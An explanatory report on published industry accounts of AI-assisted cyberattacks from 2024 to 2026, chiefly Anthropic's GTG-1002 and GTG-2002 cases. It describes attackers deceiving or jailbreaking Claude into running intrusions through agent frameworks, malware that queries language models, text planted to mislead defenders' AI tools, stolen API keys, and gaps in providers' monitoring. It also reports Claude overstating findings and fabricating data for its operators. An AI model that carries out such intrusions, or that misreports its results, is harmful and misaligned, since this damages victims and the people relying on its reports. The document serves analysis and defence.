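# Industry Reports of AI-Assisted Cyberattacks and What They Show About Offensive Capability

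## What counts as an AI-assisted attack, and who reports it

An AI-assisted cyberattack is an actual or attempted break-in to computer systems in which the attacker uses an artificial intelligence (AI) model for part of the work. The model is nearly always a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text and code that answers requests in words or writes software. Since February 2024, AI developers, security companies, some victims and a few government agencies have published accounts of such attacks, which provide most of what the public knows about how criminals and spies use AI. The reported uses range from asking a chatbot to translate a manual to having software carry out most of a break-in. Attacks *on* AI systems, such as tricking a company's chatbot into leaking data, are a separate subject, although publishers often cover the two together.

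### The stages of an intrusion

Intrusions follow much the same course with or without AI. The attacker first looks for targets, collecting names, email addresses and details of the software an organisation runs. The attacker then gets in, perhaps through a deceptive email (phishing), a stolen password or a software flaw. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day. From the first machine, the attacker spreads to others, gaining administrator's rights along the way and setting up a way to return. The attacker then finds valuable data and copies it out. Spies may stop there, but criminals often go on to extortion, threatening to publish the files or leave them encrypted unless the victim pays.

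Security people call this sequence the attack lifecycle, or the kill chain, and each firm divides it differently. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) divides the whole attack into seven stages, while Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) uses seven for only the part after the break-in. A claim that attackers use AI "at every stage" is therefore less impressive than it sounds. As early as January 2025, Google found government-backed hackers using its chatbot, Gemini, in all phases of the lifecycle, but concluded in the same report that they had become more productive without developing new capabilities.

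### Models, agents and safeguards

A language model on its own only produces text, which someone then has to act on. A developer can turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and letting it plan a step, take it, read the result and plan the next. An agent takes many steps towards a goal without a human approving each one. An agent framework is the software that gives the model tools, memory and sub-tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time.

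Where a model runs affects who can monitor its use. People reach a hosted model only through its provider's service, so the provider can keep records. The provider also applies safeguards: the model refuses some requests, separate programs called classifiers flag suspicious ones, and staff ban accounts. (Talking a model out of its refusals is called "jailbreaking.") Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where no provider is watching. Some companies also rent out open-weight models as an online service, and these companies can log the requests even though the model's developer never sees them.

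### Four roles for the model

In the oldest reports, the model answers questions and a person decides what to do with the answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) gives the example of Forest Blizzard, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, which used OpenAI's models mainly to research satellite communications and radar imaging, and also for some help with scripts.

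A model can also write code or text used in the attack itself. Microsoft reports that Coral Sleet, a North Korean group, uses AI coding tools to write, refine and rewrite its malware. Microsoft's analysts found stylistic signs of AI authorship in the group's OtterCookie malware. Phishing emails and ransom notes written by a model count too. In all these cases, people still choose what to build and whom to send it to.

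Malware can include a model as a component by calling it while running. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, describes PROMPTSTEAL, a program that the Russian group APT28 used against Ukraine. It poses as an image generator while sending requests to an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, through Hugging Face's online service. The model returns commands for collecting documents and details of the computer, and the malware runs them without checking them. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

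Finally, the model can be an operator, which chooses steps and carries them out. In the second quarter of 2026, a criminal used a team of agents to plan, build and launch a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. The case comes from Google's research, but two news accounts of it disagree about who first broke into the cloud system, and so about how much of the attack the AI carried out. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the agents broke in, while CyberInsider reports that the attacker did and used the AI tools only afterwards.

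The same group can use AI in several ways. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) notes that Forest Blizzard overlaps with the group others track as APT28, so the hackers described in the first disclosures as asking about satellites had probably also built a model into their malware by mid-2025.

The label "AI-powered attack" covers all of this, despite important differences. Google's November 2025 report lists five malware families with AI features, three seen in real operations and two marked as experimental. One of the three, FRUITSHELL, is included because it carries text meant to mislead defenders' AI tools. PROMPTFLUX, one of the experimental families, uses a model to rewrite its own code, but Google judged that it could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. In a short announcement on the same day, Google (2025) said attackers were using "AI-powered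 malware" that changes its code as it runs, but did not distinguish the working programs from the unfinished ones.

The word "autonomous" is also used loosely. Google announced in November 2026 that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" (Mancini, *Google*, The Hill, 2026), but it put the threat at "Stage 5", where AI carries out several phases of an attack with at least one human operator involved.

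### Uplift and autonomy

It helps to assess uplift and autonomy separately in any case. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than they would without it. Autonomy is the share and kind of attack decisions the model makes without a human.

An attack can involve a large uplift with hardly any autonomy, or the reverse. A swindler who knows no Japanese can use a chatbot to write to accountants in Japan. The swindler still sends every letter, but can now target victims who were previously out of reach because of the language. An experienced intruder might let an agent run a routine job that an old script did just as well. The agent makes nearly all the decisions, but the intruder only saves a few hours of work.

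How much AI adds to attackers' abilities doesn't always match how much it does without human review. Jasper Sleet is Microsoft's name for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. They stay in control throughout, but AI helps them write CVs, translate messages and produce the code their employers expect, so they can hold jobs that might otherwise be beyond them. PROMPTSTEAL is malware that runs a model's commands without anyone reviewing them, but the uplift looks small because ordinary malware has long collected files and system details with commands its author wrote in advance.

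An investigator can judge an attack's autonomy from a good enough record of who decided what. Uplift is harder to judge because it requires a comparison with an attack that never took place. In 2024, OpenAI named its baseline, citing earlier tests with outside experts that had found GPT-4 added only a little to what attackers could do with publicly available tools that use no AI. Anthropic made a far larger claim in September 2026, reported in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026). Evaluating that claim also requires knowing what such a lone operator could do before.

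The answer will also vary with the attacker. In January 2025, Google thought that AI gave skilled hackers roughly what standard attack toolkits already gave them, and helped less skilled ones learn and build tools sooner. The gain may be in speed alone. Mancini reported that John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, said the attacks in the November 2026 announcement used no groundbreaking methods. They targeted flaws that organisations had left unfixed, much faster and on a larger scale.

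### Who publishes, and why

An AI developer that runs a hosted model can see what users ask and what the model answers. A provider report describes the misuse the developer found in those records. The records can reveal a lot about an attacker. The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros, for example, asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, and Google used this information to disrupt the campaign.

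But a developer sees only what happens on its own service, so it often cannot tell whether the code worked outside the chat, and it cannot see what the attacker does with other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. A developer can also miss attackers on its own service. For its January 2025 study, Google examined how hacking groups it already knew used Gemini, a method that would miss a new group.

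Besides warning people, developers have reason to publish because a report shows that the company is watching for misuse and that its safeguards work. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Joyce (2025), a Google vice-president, called it "good news" that Gemini's safety measures were still holding attackers back. The same column recommends Gemini to defenders. Publishing can also help a company defend itself against criticism. When California sued OpenAI over the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which Mancini attributes to OpenAI models that had escaped their instructions, OpenAI responded by pointing to its own technical report.

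Security firms see attacks from the victim's side. Customers call them in after a break-in, and they collect the code, malware and other traces the attack left behind. From these traces they can reconstruct what happened inside the victim's network, but they mostly have to infer whether a model wrote a given script, and which model. These firms also have products to sell. Microsoft's 2026 report ends with a long list of the company's own security products, and the summary of Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) uses a single sentence to introduce both the shift to autonomous attacks and the Google product that defends against them.

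Google and Microsoft both develop AI and sell security services. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from Gemini with investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm. This gives Google a wider view than a company in only one of these businesses, but it also has the commercial interests of both.

A victim has its own system logs and is best placed to know what the attacker touched, but it normally cannot see the attacker's exchanges with a model. Publishing may embarrass the victim or lead to lawsuits, but it may also reassure customers and help others defend themselves. Governments hear from many victims and have intelligence that companies lack, but they keep most of it secret. They usually publish to warn possible targets or to expose a hostile state. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported PROMPTSTEAL as LAMEHUG, so a careless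 reader could count the same malware twice.

Everyone who reports AI-assisted attacks has to deal with attribution, which means judging who carried out an attack or which model the attacker used. For the first disclosures, in 2024, Microsoft drew on its tracking of more than 300 hacking groups and passed what it had observed from their infrastructure to OpenAI, which could then look for misuse on its own platform. Neither company had all the evidence on its own. Identifying the model can also be difficult because sellers may misrepresent it. In February 2026 Google reported that the sellers of Xanthorox, an underground service, claimed to have an independent model but were relying on jailbroken commercial ones.

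Outsiders can check part of a report if it includes indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as a web address or a file's fingerprint, that they can search for on their own systems. A match is good evidence that the attack reached them too, but they can't tell from it whether a model took part or how much the model decided.

Hardly anyone is required to publish reports of AI incidents. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found that, as of May 2026, laws requiring companies to report AI incidents existed only in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York. Under the EU's rules, companies report to the authorities, but nobody has to make the reports public. The two American laws apply to a handful of frontier developers, cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over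 a model, and don't require public disclosure either. The public record therefore consists mostly of cases that somebody chose to disclose. Mengesha and colleagues also warn that a rise in the number of recorded incidents could come from greater willingness to report, wider use of AI or a higher rate of harm.

### From the first disclosures to agents

The industry's regular reporting goes back to 14 February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed the accounts of five state-linked groups, two Chinese, one Iranian, one North Korean and one Russian. The groups had mostly been translating, doing research and fixing code, and neither company had seen any particularly novel attack. Few in the industry were shocked. Bajak (2024), reporting for the Associated Press, quoted the head of the security firm Tenable as saying that "of course" bad actors were using language models.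 In January 2025 Google looked at groups from more than 20 countries and again found mainly productivity gains. These findings describe people typing questions to GPT-4 and the Gemini of 2024 in a chat window, so they are a poor guide to what attackers can do with the models of late 2026. The reports began to change in November 2025, when Google described malware that called a model in live operations and Anthropic described GTG-1002, an espionage campaign in which agents did most of the work. But as late as March 2026 Microsoft had still not seen attackers use agents on a large scale, and attributed much of that to the agents' unreliability. By May Google was writing of "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. In September Anthropic saw attackers increasingly using agents to run operations from reconnaissance through to data theft, according to CircleID's *Cyberattackers Are Using AI Across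 More of the Kill Chain, Anthropic Reports*.

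## What a model provider's records can show: the 2025 Anthropic reports

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. The last two drew mainly on its own usage records. The August report described GTG-2002, a criminal who used Claude to steal data and extort money. The November report described GTG-1002, the espionage campaign in which AI agents did most of the work. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for those it catches misusing AI. The November report started a debate about how much to conclude from records that only one company can read.

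### How a provider report comes about

Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies advanced risks from AI models, told Congress in December 2025 how the company caught GTG-1002. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic's automated first screening uses classifiers that look for cyber misuse, along with YARA rules, which are patterns security analysts normally use to recognise malware. One of these systems raised an alert, and staff started investigating immediately. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity.

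An alert may concern just one account, but GTG-1002 had spread its work over many, each handling only a piece of an attack, so investigators had to connect the accounts to understand the campaign. Mapping it took about ten days. The investigators banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They also gave technical indicators to partners, including rival AI labs that have threat-sharing agreements with Anthropic. Afterwards, the company used what it had learned to improve its classifiers.

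Investigations can also start with information from outside the company. Anthropic's August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korea's fraudulent remote IT workers. Anthropic found many of their accounts by following up public reporting on the scheme, then found more by exchanging information privately with other organisations.

Published cases are a poor guide to ordinary misuse because Anthropic chooses which ones to publish. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel the company has found, and warns that they aren't typical. Even for a study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic picked accounts for which it had enough detail. Publication also comes well after detection. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and announced it on 13 November.

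### What the records contain and what they miss

A provider's record of a chat consists of the requests and the answers. When a model works as an agent, it uses the results of its earlier steps, so those results normally pass through the provider's service too. Both attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting Claude write and run software, so Anthropic could describe network scans, password tests and database searches as well as conversations.

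The records can also include planning material. The criminal behind GTG-2002 gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions with preferred methods and a cover story. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude kept notes on the systems it had found, the passwords it had collected and the progress of each attack.

Investigators can also learn from timing and volume. Anthropic recorded several operations per second over sustained periods, and concluded that the attackers were running an autonomous system rather than asking Claude for advice. Far more data also went into Claude than came out, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for people.

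The first inference is only partly convincing. Nobody can type several requests a second, so a program must have been sending them. But the attackers had written an ordinary program that kept track of each attack and moved it from one phase to the next. An investigator can't tell from the speed alone which choices Claude made and which that program made. Anthropic's announcement also misstated the speed at first, giving the peak as "thousands of requests per second". A day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

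A provider's records don't cover work done outside its own service. For example, Anthropic believes that GTG-1002 passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions succeeded, but the records don't include anything those teams did without Claude. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes a similar limit for online influence campaigns. It can see people prepare a campaign but can't see it once it goes live, and must then rely on outside research.

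A provider also sees little of what happens on the victim's side. It may see that a password worked, but not whether the victim noticed or whether the machine was a decoy. Anthropic writes that its investigation "validated" a handful of GTG-1002's intrusions but doesn't explain how.

The records also don't reliably identify the operator. People can register accounts under false names and disguise where they are connecting from. In some of the 2026 cases, attackers used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so their activity appeared under the customers' names.

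### GTG-2002: extortion with a coding agent

The criminal behind GTG-2002 targeted at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The August report describes them as "potentially" affected, and the accompanying announcement, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), calls them targets, so the total may include some organisations that lost nothing.

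Claude Code searched for vulnerable systems, helped during live break-ins, modified malware and sorted the stolen data. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files rather than encrypt them as a ransomware gang would. Claude studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote each victim a tailored ransom note. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid, and a provider may have no way of knowing.

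In August, Anthropic emphasized how much the criminal had left to Claude, writing that the model made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take. In November, to show how much further GTG-1002 had gone, it wrote that humans had been "very much in the loop" in the earlier case. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a person can direct an operation closely and still leave many choices to the software. Readers can't tell, because Anthropic published no real transcripts. The sample instructions, attack summaries and ransom notes in the August report are simulations written by its staff.

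### GTG-1002: espionage with human approval

Anthropic described the second case in a full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and in a shorter web post with the same title. The attackers, whom Anthropic identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group, tried to break into roughly 30 organisations and failed in most cases. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

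The attackers first built an agent framework around Claude Code. They used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to other software, to connect the framework to hacking tools, most of them open-source programs that security testers also use. They also deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. An operator could then enter a target, and the framework would assign jobs to several copies of Claude.

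Claude explored the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. It reported to a person, who decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials and tested where they worked. A person reviewed these and authorised their use on particularly sensitive systems. Claude then searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value, and a person approved what to take.

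In its web post, Anthropic estimates that people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". "Campaign" seems to mean the attack on a single target. If so, 30 complete attacks would have required 120 to 180 human decisions. The actual number was probably lower, because most of the attacks never got far enough to need the later approvals.

The people involved also had to check Claude's work. According to the full report, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The web post is milder, saying that Claude "didn't always work perfectly".

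False claims are a problem for investigators too, because Claude's notes to its operators are part of the evidence. If Claude wrote that it had obtained an administrator's password, an investigator would still need the result of a login attempt, or word from the victim, to confirm it. Anthropic evidently made some checks of this kind, since it knows that some claims were false. It hasn't published how many claims it checked or what proportion were wrong.

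In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said a person had to review Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude could start testing them. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checks Claude's output or sends Claude back to do more work.

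### What the 80–90% figure measures

The best-known claim in the November report is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. But what people mean by "the work" has changed as they have repeated the figure. US senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) cited it in a December letter asking the National Cyber Director how the government was responding. The table compares their version with Anthropic's.

| Where the figure appears | What AI did 80–90% of |
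|---|---|
| Anthropic, full report | "tactical operations", or "all tactical work" |
| Anthropic, web post | the campaign |
| Graham's written testimony | the campaign's tasks |
| Graham's spoken testimony | work that previously required humans |
| Hassan and Ernst | the operation, "without any human involvement" |

The word "tactical" matters because a count of tactical work would leave out choosing the targets, which is a strategic decision, and building the framework, which was preparation. Without that word, the figure seems to cover the whole attack. The full report puts the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", which encourages this reading. Graham's spoken version instead compares the campaign with how people used to carry out such attacks, so it is a claim about uplift.

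Anthropic says it based the figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it doesn't say what it counted as one piece of work. That choice can change the figure greatly, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an attacker targets five organisations in an operation with 1,000 recorded actions. A person takes 20 of them, four for each organisation: choosing it as a target, then approving the break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the copying of data. The model takes the other 980, mostly scans, login attempts and searches. The model does 98 percent of the work when measured by number of actions, but a person chooses every target, and the model couldn't complete any of the attacks without a person's approval.

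Now count time instead. If each of the model's actions takes ten seconds and each human decision takes three minutes, the model works for about 2 hours 43 minutes and the person for an hour. The AI's share drops to 73 percent. If the attacker also spent 80 hours building the framework, and we include those hours, it drops to about 3 percent. (An attacker who reused the framework on hundreds of targets would spread those hours more thinly, and the AI's share would climb again.)

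Failed actions also add to the count. If the model made another 1,000 login attempts and they all failed, it would have taken 1,980 of 2,000 actions, and its share would have risen to 99 percent without the attacker gaining anything.

Anthropic's own figures have the same problem. For one example of finding and exploiting a weakness, the full report gives one to four hours of work by Claude and two to ten minutes by a person. For an example of extracting a database, it gives two to six hours by Claude and five to twenty minutes by a person. Pairing the low estimates with each other, and the high ones with each other, gives a human share of 3 to 5 percent of the time. That is well below the 10 to 20 percent in the same report, so Anthropic must have been counting something else or including human work not shown in these examples.

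Some of the human work certainly falls outside Anthropic's records. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the entire system. People may also have spent a good deal of time checking Claude's results, much of it outside Anthropic's service.

Dividing the work between humans and AI also leaves out ordinary software. When Claude starts a network scanner that tests thousands of addresses, a program that existed long before language models does most of the labour. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote in comments quoted by CyberScoop that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools.

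Anthropic also estimated uplift. Klein thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten people, and Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that one operator had used Claude to do the work of a ten-person team. Graham called this estimate preliminary and illustrated it with the 80–90% figure, so that figure isn't independent evidence for it. Anthropic has not published a comparison with a human team attacking similar targets.

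### Checking the report from outside

Security researchers soon objected that they couldn't verify the November report because it contains no indicators of compromise and doesn't name the victims or the hacking tools. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that it gave defenders nothing to act on. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports his suggestion that Anthropic left the indicators out because it didn't want anyone to challenge its account. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer. The Stack pointed out that the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier, in a report on another group that it believed was using language models.

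Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but hadn't wanted to release them publicly. This would have helped those partners protect themselves, but everyone else still had to rely on the company's account of what had happened.

Publishing the indicators would have settled only part of the argument, since they can't show how much Claude decided. Easterly asked for evidence that bears more directly on that question, including prompts, code samples and failures. Some of that evidence could help other attackers, which is a reason to withhold it from the public but not from a trusted outside reviewer.

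Another critic, who writes as djnn, complained that the report didn't match the attack to the standard catalogue of hacking techniques. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the catalogue, has since added an entry for the attack that lists more than two dozen techniques. The entry makes the case easier to compare with others, but it isn't a second investigation. Every technique in it cites the same reference, and the descriptions closely follow Anthropic's report. The senators and journalists also relied on Anthropic's account, so the story's appearance in many places is little evidence that it is right.

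Details can also change as people repeat a report. At the House hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign the first AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". Graham's written testimony described the targets as foreign governments and global companies, some of which may have been American. Two weeks earlier, Hassan and Ernst had asked whether the group had targeted any US agencies.

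Anthropic has since published more technical evidence. For several cases, its September 2026 report includes indicators such as network addresses and domains the attackers used. But the report covers operations Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so it doesn't help anyone check the company's account of GTG-1002.

### The grounds for naming China

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but the November report didn't explain why. Klein and Graham later gave some of the reasons. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and the targets matched what Chinese intelligence would want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took lunch breaks, and had weekends and a Chinese holiday off. Klein said there was other evidence that he couldn't disclose.

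The working hours are the weakest of these reasons. Several other countries share China's time zone, and a careful impostor could keep the same hours. The holiday narrows the possibilities somewhat. Overlapping infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published it, so outsiders can't tell how distinctive the overlap was. MITRE more cautiously describes a "likely China nexus", and Anthropic itself referred to a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign in September 2026.

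Some observers wondered why Chinese spies would use an American company's model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that such a group could have built something in-house and avoided the scrutiny of a provider with a large security team. She suspected that the attackers wanted to be noticed. Graham thought they probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. Anthropic's records might show what the operators asked for, but probably not why they picked Claude.

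### Old tools and few successes

In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Beaumont also said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. The article reports that many researchers similarly compare AI's contribution to that of Metasploit, a toolkit that has helped people exploit known software flaws for decades. It also questions the value of the automation if only a few of the 30 attacks succeeded, and raises the possibility that people working by hand would have done better.

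Anthropic agrees about the tools. It reported that the attackers relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source software and put their own effort into connecting the tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. The company's claim is about speed and scale. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, accepted that claim and saw a real benefit for attackers who care more about breaking into many targets than about staying hidden.

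The low success rate weakens Anthropic's case less than it seems to, since an attacker can keep trying if each attempt takes only a few minutes of a person's attention. We also can't tell from the rate whether AI helped or hindered the attackers, because nobody knows how many of the same organisations a human team would have broken into. The time operators spent checking false results would reduce the benefit of using AI, but Anthropic hasn't estimated how much time they spent.

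Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted the story for a different reason. He told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. His doubt was reasonable in November 2025, when many professionals found agents unreliable, but it is harder to defend now that Anthropic has described several attacks in which agents worked for hours or days at a time.

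GTG-1002 gives less support to Anthropic's claim that less experienced groups could "now potentially" carry out attacks like this. The company described the attackers as sophisticated and well resourced, and Klein said that skilled human work had gone into the framework. A beginner with a Claude account would not have had that framework. The claim became more plausible later, when Anthropic found attackers using similar frameworks that were publicly available.

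### Commercial and political motives

A provider that reports misuse of its own model has a reason to understate it, because the misuse shows that its safeguards failed, in this case for up to two weeks. It also has a reason to exaggerate, because the misuse shows that the model can do difficult work. Daniel Card, a security researcher, dismissed the November report as "marketing guff", and a consultant who goes by Kostas T called it "90% Flex 10% Value".

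The report is partly promotional. Near the end, Anthropic argues that it should keep developing models that people can misuse in this way because the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. It adds that its investigators used Claude extensively on the case. But Anthropic also discloses that Claude often exaggerated its results, which a company interested only in advertising would probably have left out. That admission is among the more credible parts of the report because it weakens the company's main claim.

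Anthropic also used the case to argue for policies. Graham told Congress that it showed the need for government testing of models, more sharing of threat information and keeping advanced chips out of China. Restricting chips would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as Chinese hackers.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the most serious accusation. When Senator Chris Murphy reacted to the report with alarm, LeCun replied that people who wanted "regulatory capture", in which an industry or part of it bends regulation to its advantage, were manipulating Murphy. LeCun said Anthropic was using dubious studies to frighten people so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence".

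The November report calls for stronger safeguards across AI platforms but doesn't mention open models. Developers of open-weight models can't monitor users or ban accounts the way Anthropic did. Rules requiring such measures could therefore favour companies with hosted models, so LeCun's worry about where the argument might lead has some basis. He offered no evidence that this was Anthropic's purpose. His own employer also had a stake, since it had released its Llama models with open weights.

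## What attackers did with AI in the 2026 reports

In September 2026 Anthropic described five more operations, besides GTG-1002, in which attackers used Claude to break into organisations or tried to. They took place between December 2025 and August 2026, and the attackers ranged from suspected Russian spies to a lone activist. Google published four editions of its AI Threat Tracker during the year and judged attackers' progress more serious each time.

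The five groups used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on those two, which it says have safeguards that greatly limit harmful cyber work. Attackers may also have lacked access to them or used them undetected. Whatever the reason, the cases are poor evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do for an attacker.

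### Spies and students

Anthropic's evidence on the group it calls GTG-20006 fits public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group with ties to the Russian state. GTG-20006 spied on governments, armed forces, diplomats and drone makers, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built and who supplied its components. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. It also broke into at least three firms that run hotel wifi, hoping to reach guests connected with Ukraine.

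GTG-20006 used Claude throughout, from drawing up lists of targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic puts most weight on how the group maintained its malware. Attackers normally have to rework their tools once security products recognise them, which takes time and money. GTG-20006 had agents watch for this and rebuild the malware automatically. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, but says attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory" and gives no figures for how often the rebuilding worked or how long it took.

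The group's members mainly stepped in to refine these workflows. Anthropic places the group in the middle of its range of autonomy because a person made each targeting decision, but it also mentions scheduled jobs that collected victims' files with nobody involved. These descriptions are compatible because parts of the operation ran under different amounts of supervision.

Microsoft had already described the hotel wifi attacks in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. This gives the case some outside support that GTG-1002 lacked. But Anthropic cites Microsoft only for how the theft worked and how the malware reached victims, not for what Claude did.

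GTG-10007 was a team of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. Two were computing undergraduates, and one of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for offensive security work at another. Anthropic calls their work espionage. They took students' personal data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic also writes that the team did hands-on work only against victims in China. It doesn't explain how this fits with the theft from the agency, which the automated part of the operation may have carried out.

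The team is best known for searching for zero-days. Agents examined security products and network equipment around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month. These are only leads, because a model can easily report a flaw that doesn't exist or that no attacker could use. The team did confirm several unknown flaws in one security product in its own lab, and it obtained working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for several families of network equipment. It then tried to attack government organisations with such equipment. Anthropic doesn't report whether any of those attempts succeeded.

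Another part of the operation ran without a human in the loop. Thirteen agents collected documents on a schedule from websites, including American military sites, and passed them on to be summarized and scored. This was the most autonomous work in the case, but it was among the least harmful because the material was public. People took a direct part in the intrusions, which were more harmful.

### Extortionists and a lone activist

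GTG-50014 covers several clusters of criminals that Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data in bulk and demands money not to publish it. One affiliate broke into an online software provider and through it stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attackers then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which work like temporary passes to an account, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. A break-in at another software provider exposed thousands of customer organisations.

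The human operator's role here was to set a goal, such as finding out what a stolen password gave access to. The agent then studied the system, wrote and ran scripts, and reported back until the task was done. Anthropic adds that the operators often may not have understood the systems they were stealing from.

Anthropic presents some of the most alarming details only as the attackers' claims. After breaking into an energy company, attackers claimed that they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in people's homes. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same attacker was extorting. Anthropic states more definitely that attackers reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, but it doesn't say that they copied the records.

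GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist's agents took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions, from a platform that parties use to manage campaigns. The activist also stole lists of party donors and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. The activist combined this material with data from older leaks, tens of millions of rows in all, and built a dark web search engine where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement.

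The activist also used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and took over at least four sites with it. Of the five cases, this one looks most like one person doing what used to take a team. Agents scouted the targets, reviewed code and checked the findings of several AI models. This supports the warning in OpenAI's 2026 report that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, and it means the results can't be attributed to Claude alone.

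The Russian-speaking criminals behind GTG-50020 had previously robbed hotel booking and financial technology companies. After one theft of about 26 gigabytes of data, they sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million. They then broke into a system that one AI vendor used for automated evaluations, stole the vendor's credentials for several AI providers, and attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Their stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. They tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

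A person in GTG-50020 set the scope for each target, and AI agents scouted it, attacked it and rechecked what they found. The group also ran a separate system that tested and attacked web applications without supervision. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the thirty companies the group broke into, so the campaign's pace shows only how fast the group could attempt attacks.

### Stealing access to AI

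GTG-50020 was unusual in wanting an unreleased model, but several groups stole ordinary access to AI. Companies that build on a hosted model use an API key, a secret code that lets their software send requests billed to their account. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, run attacks at the owner's expense and hide their own identity behind the owner's. The activist worked for a month using only stolen keys. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations.

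Attackers also trade in stolen AI credentials. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold what it advertised as cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. The software that customers installed to use the service stole their real Anthropic credentials for sale to other resellers. Anthropic says that in all the cases it describes, the keys came from customers' systems and not its own.

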